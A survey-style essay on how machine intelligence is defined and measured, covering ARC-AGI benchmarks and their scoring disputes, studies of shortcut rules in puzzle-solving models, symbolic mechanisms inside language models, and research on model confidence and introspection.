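The main experiment by Beger, Mitchell and colleagues used the second method. They took 480 test grids from ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "above and below". Three models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to give both the finished grid and the rule in plain English. The team sorted the rules by hand as "intended" if they used the concept behind the puzzle, "unintended" if they fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if they didn't fit them. For comparison, the team used rules that people had written in an earlier study.

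In one puzzle, the solver had to pick out the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occurred least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fitted the examples and happened to produce the right answer, but it has nothing to do with being in the middle. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removed the first two. That rule also fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

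The table gives the results for models that received the grids as digits and could run programs. The last four columns divide the correct answers.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
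| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

By accuracy alone, o3 was slightly better than people. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The human figure is less certain than it looks because nearly a fifth of people's correct answers came with no usable rule. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since only 9% of the rules the team could classify were unintended or incorrect, but the real gap could be smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures, in which colours have no numbers to sort by.

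A model's stated rule might not be how it found its answer. Beger and colleagues found that, for all three models, the grid followed from the rule given with it in over 90% of cases. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models found their answers, but not proof. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

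When the models saw pictures instead of digits, accuracy understated their grasp of the concepts instead of overstating it. o3 produced the correct grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could grasp the concept and still get the answer wrong.

### Using one rule for several jobs

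A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than turn an input into an output. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on five tasks for each of 400 ARC-AGI puzzles. The models had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent an example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. They solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the standard way but completed all five tasks correctly for only 21% to 58%.

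Some of that drop comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A model that did each job correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would do all five correctly only 59% of the time. To test how much the variety of jobs mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every job. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five jobs again, and in 20.2% when given a single job five times. Variety matters, but many of the failures seem to come from the model's unreliability even when it repeats the same job.

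They also report that models' answers contradict rules the models have written correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another job was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. However, a low figure was expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The model also did each job in a fresh conversation, without seeing its program. A model can evidently write a correct rule in one conversation and fail to follow it in another, but it is hard to say how much people differ from models in this, because no group of people did the five jobs.

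Models can also be unreliable when the task stays the same. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for *ConceptARC at Scale*, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. This pattern could come from a shortcut that works on only some grids or from mistakes in applying the right rule. A solver that always knew the rule but had a 10% chance of a mistake on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

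Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got all ten test grids right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58%, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three. The network could apparently learn many of the rules, but not from three examples, which is a failure of efficiency more than of abstraction.

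### Abstract roles inside a language model

Researchers can also look for abstract concepts inside a model. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a simple task. For instance, after "lamp fig lamp" and "river coin river", the model has to complete "moon shoe" with "moon". The pattern is ABA, and the words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model solved 95% of such problems, including ones with the pattern ABB.

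It is difficult to tell whether the model represents the role A or just the word "lamp". Yang and colleagues compared texts such as "lamp fig lamp" and "fig lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. They copied the activity of one small component of the model at the final "lamp" from one text into the other. This should change nothing if the component carried only the word, but should shift the model's answer towards the one the other pattern requires if it carried the role. The answer shifted this way for certain components.

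From such experiments they describe a three-stage process. Components in the early layers mark the role each word plays, those in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and those in the later layers retrieve the word that has that role. This is direct evidence that a language model can use an abstract variable and that the variable affects its answers. But it covers only one model and one kind of rule, based on whether two words are the same, and a model could handle ABA this way and still use shortcuts on harder problems.

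The evidence is weaker for richer rules. Mondorf and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B tended to represent two puzzles more similarly if they required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects. A puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of a puzzle with a different one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure fell to 72%. But they didn't alter the representations to see whether the model's answers changed, so the model may not use them.

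Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. In one version of the training data, each word appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could succeed by memorizing which words were which. In another, any word could appear in either role. Both kinds of network did almost perfectly on ordinary tests. But altering the internal representation of the role switched the answer in 98% of cases when words could appear in either role during training, and almost never when each word appeared in only one.

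Some of the networks also formed concepts slowly. Trained on only 50 or 100 different words, they reached high accuracy without using abstract roles and developed them only after much more training. More varied training sped this up. With 100 words, altering the role switched the answer in 5% of cases for networks that had just mastered two patterns, but in 95% for networks that had just mastered ten.

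### Whether shortcuts matter

Beger and colleagues do not count a right answer as evidence of human-like abstraction if it depends on a coincidence, such as how the colours are numbered. A solver that relies on coincidences will fail when they disappear, and people will find its reasoning hard to follow. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) goes further, holding that machines that think like people should also share people's biases and patterns of error. That standard is reasonable for a model of human psychology but too strict for a definition of intelligence, since an intelligent alien might make quite different mistakes.

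The opposing view is that people use shortcuts too, and that only transfer matters. Many drivers can drive an unfamiliar car without knowing how an engine works. An "unintended" rule is also just one that the puzzle's designers didn't have in mind. A few examples never determine a single rule, and people might sort colours by number too if they had to solve the puzzles as digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether they would. They reply that they object to inferring human-like concepts from high scores, which is unsafe whatever people would do with digits.

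Some unintended rules are worse than others. A rule that depends on how someone numbered the colours is a poor generalization because the numbering is arbitrary. But in a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude found the bottom shape by looking for the colour that filled the smallest share of the area it spanned. The shapes on top hide part of the one below, so this is a fair clue, and it would have worked on the puzzle's other test grids too. It would fail if the bottom shape were large and mostly uncovered.

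To settle the dispute, researchers could redraw the puzzles a model has solved so that the intended rule still holds but the coincidence disappears. If the model then failed mainly on puzzles it had first solved with unintended rules, its original score overstated its ability to abstract. If it did equally well on all of them, it could use the intended concept when the shortcuts no longer worked, and relying on them had been harmless. The researchers should also give people the puzzles as digits, to find out how much of the difference comes from the format.

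Li and Webb ran a small version of this test. They took networks trained on words with fixed roles and reversed the roles, so that words that had always been A appeared as B. Networks trained on 100 words failed, although they had done almost perfectly on the ordinary test. Networks trained on a much larger vocabulary passed, even though memorizing the roles would have been enough in training.

Suppose a machine passed every test of transfer by using an enormous collection of shortcuts, much like Block's table. Someone who cares only about transfer would call it intelligent, but someone who defines intelligence as abstraction would want to examine its internal workings, as Yang and colleagues did.

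### The five cases

The chess program examines particular moves in particular positions, and it can't apply what it does to another game. A human player who has learned not to attack before her own king is safe might apply the same idea to a business or a military campaign. The program has little or no intelligence by Thurstone's definition, but Ng would call it intelligent at chess because he defines intelligence separately for each concept.

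Natural selection resembles Thurstone's lowest level because it tries out complete organisms and eliminates failures only after they occur. It also doesn't transfer solutions between distant species. Birds and bats, for example, evolved wings separately. Ng nevertheless counts a species that produces offspring as intelligent, because each generation provides new examples of the same kind. This is far from ordinary usage, with no obvious gain in fruitfulness.

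The woman with the billion dollars has the same concepts she had the day before. But she might seem more intelligent under Ng's definition, since she can now hire an animator to produce convincing cartoons in any style. An evaluator would have to specify that she must do the work herself.

We could test whether the pupil has formed a new concept by replacing the pieces with buttons or making the board larger. If she still plays legally, she has probably grasped the rules and not just copied the moves she saw. This is true even if she plays badly, since she can understand the rules without having learned any strategy. Learning from a single demonstration is weaker evidence, because the game may closely resemble one she already knows.

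Research on smaller and older models suggests that a frontier language model probably has many abstract concepts, but it may not use them reliably. To judge its intelligence by this definition, an evaluator would have to change the surface details of familiar problems and see how much its score drops, because a high score on the familiar versions isn't enough. Ng, by contrast, would call the model intelligent at whatever it does well, even if its parameters never changed again.

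## The ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence exactly, so he published a practical test alongside it in 2019, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Two harder versions have followed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests, checks scores and holds a yearly competition. Five AI laboratories sponsor it, and an academic panel audits its testing, according to ARC Prize.

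### A puzzle with a hidden rule

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Here is a very easy puzzle of this kind, with 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow:

```
Example 1
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 3 0   →    0 3 4 3 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

Example 2
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 0 0   →    0 3 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0        0 3 3 3 0

New grid
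3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0
3 0 0 3 0 3 0 0 0   →   ?
3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3 0
```

The rule is to fill closed green outlines with yellow. In the answer, the left-hand shape contains two yellow cells, although the only filled shape in the examples contained one. The right-hand shape stays unfilled because its outline has a gap.

Solving the puzzle requires the concepts of an object and of inside and outside, but no words, arithmetic or general knowledge. Chollet thinks people are born with these concepts, as part of what he calls Core Knowledge. His formula divides by priors plus experience, and the test is designed to try to make both equal for everyone. If all test-takers start with the same relevant knowledge and see the same few examples, those who solve more puzzles must be learning more efficiently.

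Chollet also tried to make it hard for a program to score well through extensive training alone. Every puzzle has its own rule, so mastering one gives a program little help with the next, and each puzzle comes with too few examples to train a neural network in the usual way. Official scores come from private puzzles that developers can't see.

### How machines overtook the first two versions

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-coded grid operations. Over the next few years, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34% in early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). This was good evidence for Chollet's claim that more training data would not be enough.

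Scores rose once systems could adapt to each new puzzle. In the 2024 competition, one method, briefly retraining a model on each puzzle's examples, brought the score to 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.5%, though Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* notes that it needed extensive computing power. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5%, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

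ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but used rules with several steps, or with symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize (2025) had checked that at least two people could solve each puzzle. In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0%.

That December, according to ARC Prize, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. By July 2026, the best verified score was 92.5%. In September, OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in its own table. In the yearly competition, where systems have to run offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

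### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A player might press a key, see a block move, find that walls stop it, and notice several moves later that touching a certain cell changes the block's colour. Later levels combine rules the player learned in earlier ones.

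The test has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers used program length to check that games were new. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level on their first attempt.

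The score depends on how many actions a player uses compared with people. For each level the player completes,

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h ÷ a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among first-time players who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero. (The formula printed in the paper squares the 1.15 as well, but the paper's text and the official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, do not.) Later levels count for more, because a beginner can sometimes get through the first one by luck.

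Suppose a model completes four levels of a five-level game:

| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 | 1.15 (limited from 1.56) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 7.51 |

The model's score for the game is 7.51 ÷ 15, or about 50%. It could not have scored more than 10 ÷ 15, or about 67%, however fast it was, because a game's score can't exceed the weight of the completed levels. The total score is the average over all games.

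Squaring heavily penalizes trial and error. A model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. In official runs, the testers also stop a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for an hour between two key presses without lowering its score.

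ARC Prize made the scoring rule more lenient soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was at first the second-best of the ten people, and beating it earned no extra credit. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under that rule and has 0.50% in the April version of the paper, the highest score of any model at release. Under both rules, models scored close to zero on games that ordinary people could finish.

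### The dispute over harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It shows the model the grid, passes on its move and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see on the next turn. In March, ARC Prize refused to report official scores for models with specially built harnesses because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers'. It had found that a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize's own harness carried the model's written reply over to the next turn but discarded the private reasoning behind it.

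OpenAI objected in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it turned on two features of its standard developer service. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarizes old material when a session gets too long. With both on, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI reports a tripling in its title, so the two scores may come from different games.

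Chollet largely accepted the objection. He still ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but said general settings available to every customer were fair if developers reported them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes two scores. One uses its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model writes. The other uses its Provider Adapter harness, which lets the model use its maker's features for keeping reasoning and summarizing.

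| Model | Date of score | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December 2026 | 81.2% | |

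The December figures come from Faisal. Some news coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the progress because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, which is still a large gain for two months.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. But the headline goes too far, because the adapter contains no hints about the games and only lets the model keep more of its own work. A person who forgot her reasons after every move and had only her notes would also play badly. Nobody in the human tests had to play that way, so in this respect the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

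The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because they all get the same minimal interface. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win with that interface. That seems reasonable, since writing good notes is a useful skill, but a low score on this harness may reflect poor notes as much as slow learning.

### The case that machines became better learners

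In April 2026, when scores were still below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By that standard, the rise to 99.9% by September should count as substantial progress.

The action counts support him. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. A system that searched blindly would need far more. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games, but admits it was wrong. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

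Astra's notes also read as if it understood the games. It invented a compact shorthand for each one, recording where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves had to come next. Opus 5 had written reflection equations for a game nobody had explained to it. The notes ARC Prize quotes are from public games, which Astra might have seen in training. But it scored 62.7% and 99.9% on private games unlike the public ones, so it can't have got those scores just by remembering solutions.

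### The case that developers bought the skill

Developers who can't see the private puzzles can still make millions of similar ones. They ask a model to invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the next model on the successful reasoning. With enough practice puzzles, little in the private set is new to the model. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which digit stood for which colour, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses.

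This doesn't prove that the scores came entirely from practice, since models could have learned the colours from the many web pages about ARC. But the competition shows how much special preparation can achieve. NVIDIA's team won in 2025 with a small model trained on synthetic puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, under rules that required systems to run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. That is higher than Astra's score on the Standard harness, although the private games were different. Few people would conclude that Tufa's system is more intelligent than Astra, because Tufa designed its system for these games. An entry from earlier in the year treated each game as a programming problem.

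Frontier models may have had some special preparation for ARC-AGI-3 too. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar games. Witness is only one small benchmark, and the results don't show what training data Anthropic used, but this kind of check could distinguish better learning from skill gained by training on similar games. A model that has become a better learner should improve by a similar amount on unfamiliar games that its developers had no reason to prepare for.

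Cost is more ambiguous. Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished, so Astra cost about twenty times as much. The gap is vastly larger if we count only the energy a person's brain uses, which ARC Prize estimates would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. But the cost of a given score tends to fall quickly. In December 2025, a score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2 cost $30 a puzzle. About half a year later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% at a cost Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

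More computation doesn't always mean more brute force. On the Standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while its run with no reasoning effort cost $49,791 and scored only 35.2%. Chollet's formula doesn't include computing power, so a high bill shows inefficiency in a wider sense than the one he defined.

### What the scores leave out

ARC Prize describes its benchmark as measuring general intelligence "through skill acquisition efficiency", but ARC scores don't include a measure of the test-taker's priors. The design depends on test-takers having only Core Knowledge to draw on, which is roughly true of a person who has never seen such a puzzle. A model may have practised on a million of them, and its score isn't adjusted for that practice.

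Two unusual systems show how misleading this can be. CompressARC, a small neural network with no training before it sees a puzzle, learns only from that puzzle. It solved 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Chollet's formula divides by experience, so it might give CompressARC more credit per puzzle than a frontier model. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for short programs, guided by pattern-finders for things like objects, and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger take this as a sign of fluid intelligence. Chollet would presumably ask how much of that intelligence was their own, built into the pattern-finders they wrote.

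ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to his formula because it counts some of the experience a player needs. Action efficiency differs slightly from learning efficiency, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats them as the same. An action can reveal anything from nothing to a whole rule, and the count begins only when the game does, so it leaves out everything a model learned in training.

The games may also test abilities that have little to do with learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes performance on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning, whereas ARC Prize meant the games to test reasoning. ARC Prize argues that models can perceive the grids well enough, since Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game once it had the Duke harness. But that harness let the model examine the game with Python code, which could have made up for poor perception.

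These explanations are compatible, but how much each explains differs between versions. On the first two, practice on similar puzzles probably explains much of the rise, but not all of it, because enormous language models made little progress before they could reason at length. On ARC-AGI-3, models play private games about as efficiently as people do, which is hard to explain without some improvement in learning from new experience. The size of that improvement by Chollet's definition is unknown, because only the developers know what the models practised on.

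### A new test or a new definition

ARC Prize says it has changed its tests but not its definition of AGI, which is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The tests are meant to measure what it calls the "residual gap" between current AI and that goal, so they have to change as AI improves. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, and it maintained this after Astra's result. Its reasons are that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

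The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so a new version is almost bound to start with low scores. A score of 0.50% showed that such tasks still existed, but not that models were two hundred times worse than people at learning in general, because Chollet's formula averages over every task in the learner's scope, not just the ones where machines do worst.

The claim that only the test changed is plainly right for ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format with harder rules, but less clearly right for ARC-AGI-3. In the 2019 formula, a learner receives a task and feedback, while the new paper describes intelligence as efficiency in exploring, building a model, setting goals and carrying out plans. Exploration fits the old formula well enough, because a player who chooses her moves is choosing her experience. Discovering how to win also fits, as part of acquiring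 the skill. But the agent is also expected to pick targets from its "own intrinsic drive", and the formula has no term for that.

ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans for early 2027, may be even harder to fit to Chollet's definition. Faisal reports that it will test whether machines can come up with new ideas. Chollet's formula needs a threshold of skill that counts as solving the task. That threshold is easy to set for a grid with one right answer, but for an invention, an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as success.

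## Intelligence as reflection

Johannes Kepler spent years trying to fit the orbit of Mars to a combination of circles. His best attempt differed from Tycho Brahe's observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Instead of blaming the observations, he decided that his theory was wrong, and he eventually replaced the circles with an ellipse. If intelligence is reflection, the main thing to explain is how people notice that their reasoning, concepts or aims are inadequate and change them.

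Definitions of intelligence that include reflection usually include other things too. Alfred Binet, who helped devise the first practical intelligence test, considered judgement the fundamental faculty, but Terman's 1916 summary of his views also included "the power of auto-criticism". Several definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection also involve a mind that changes itself. Jean Piaget wrote that intelligence constantly modifies its schemata, or mental frameworks, to fit new experience. Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". According to the AI researcher Hideyuki Nakashima, an intelligent system has to learn what counts as processing information properly, because nobody can give it the criteria in advance.

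### Three senses of reflection

Monitoring means tracking how well one's own reasoning is going. A weather forecaster who knows which of her forecasts are likely to be wrong is good at this, even if she has never changed her methods or wondered whether forecasting is worth doing.

Revising concepts means changing the ideas or methods one thinks with, as Kepler did.

Questioning one's goals means asking whether they are worth having. A lawyer who gives up a successful career because she no longer sees the point of it has done this, even if she has always been a poor judge of her own arguments.

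A small child learning English is a harder case. She often starts by saying "went", which she has copied from adults. Later she says "goed", because she has picked up the rule for the past tense, and later still she goes back to "went". She has revised her grammar twice without questioning her goals, and probably without noticing that anything was wrong with it. Someone who thinks reflection requires examining one's own thinking would say she hasn't reflected. By that standard, a machine whose concepts change during training hasn't shown reflection either.

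### Knowing when one is wrong

Researchers often study monitoring by asking people or machines how confident they are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is sensitive if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Suppose a student gets 70 of 100 questions right. If she is 70% confident in every answer, she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't show which 30 are wrong. If she is 99% confident in the right answers and 95% confident in the wrong ones, she is badly overconfident about her mistakes, but a teacher could find all 30 by picking out the answers with lower confidence.

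In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models were well calibrated on various multiple-choice questions. Training with human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training tends to favour confident replies. Calibration also depends on how confidence is measured, because the probability a model assigns to an answer can differ from the confidence it states in words, which is usually too high.

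A model can also do well on one test of confidence and badly on another. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) gave five tasks to eight models and compared them with 69 people. On one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 out of 100, the best of the eight. On another, which asked for twelve facts, it scored 41, the worst. It gave eleven of its answers a confidence of 100 and the twelfth 95, whether they were right or wrong. Twelve questions are too few to say much about how well the model monitors itself in general.

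A model with sensitive confidence might still know little about itself, because some questions are hard for everyone. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. If two models know their own abilities, and only one says it can answer a question, that one should be more likely to get it right. The paper found almost no such relationship after allowing for the fact that some models were more accurate overall. On questions of fact, the models mostly agreed about which ones were hard, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it.

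Mathematics seemed to be an exception because reasoning models tried to solve the problems before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because they were looking for models that could judge their capabilities without using them. Their standard is too strict for a definition of intelligence. When someone is asked whether she can solve a crossword clue, she will often try it first, and noticing that she is stuck is a valid way of monitoring her reasoning.

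The models also seem to leave unused some of the information they generate about their chances of success. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical rule based on surface features of a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success at least as well as the model's final yes-or-no answer.

### Planting a concept inside a model

A language model has learned from many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so it can write a convincing one without examining anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study that first appeared in 2025, tests whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state. Lindsey changed that state and checked whether the reports changed too.

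Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers that represent its internal state, as it processed a request to talk about a particular word, such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented the concept of dust. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and it had to name the concept. Requiring this order ruled out cases in which the model inferred the injection from what it had already written about dust.

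With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Adding the patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so the patterns weren't just making the model more agreeable. In one failed trial, the model wrote "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed" after an injection of "ocean", even though it had just denied detecting a thought.

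Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday error detection. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's activations from before the reply, it claimed to have intended the word. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state, not just judging whether it fitted the conversation.

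These experiments are good evidence that some of a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state, but much weaker evidence that the model knows what that state is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large open models. The models could often tell that something had happened but not identify the concept, and then tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Lindsey had similarly found that Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials when he injected strong random patterns with no known meaning.

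*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can distinguish interference with their activations from interference with their prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both detected concepts injected into their activations. But when the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, both models often reported an injection too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Both may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

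Singh and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's models in this way, and they don't claim that language models can't introspect. They point out that a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity got too large. That output would be accurate and depend on the system's internal state, but hardly anyone would call it self-examination. Lindsey acknowledges that he hasn't directly shown that the model represents its own thoughts as thoughts.

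The size of the effect also depends on the prompt, which makes the ability hard to rely on. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving Llama-70B a document about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while Qwen-32B did better with such information.

Some earlier evidence of introspection has a simpler explanation. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) divided sentences into two groups according to the activity they caused inside a model, then found that the model could learn from examples which group a new sentence belonged to. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words alone that did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have succeeded by using the words, without monitoring its own activity, much as someone can guess that her pulse will rise during a horror film without feeling it.

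People are often bad at introspection too. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people invent explanations for their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. A definition that required accurate knowledge of one's own mental processes might exclude most people. A more reasonable definition would require that a mind can often catch its mistakes. A language model can do this by checking its written work, even if it has little access to its activations.

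### Creating new concepts

Kepler noticed an error and also found a better idea to replace the old one. Benson-Tilsen thinks current AI systems have shown little sign that they can create new concepts this way. He suspects that what they learn stays close to the human text they were trained on, and people write down very little about how they think. He borrows a comparison to working out how a metal-casting machine works just by watching commodity prices rise and fall.

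Some of his critics think that training already produces all the concepts a model needs. Others think that combining existing concepts will take AI far enough. Still others see no need to talk about concepts if we can measure which tasks a model can do.

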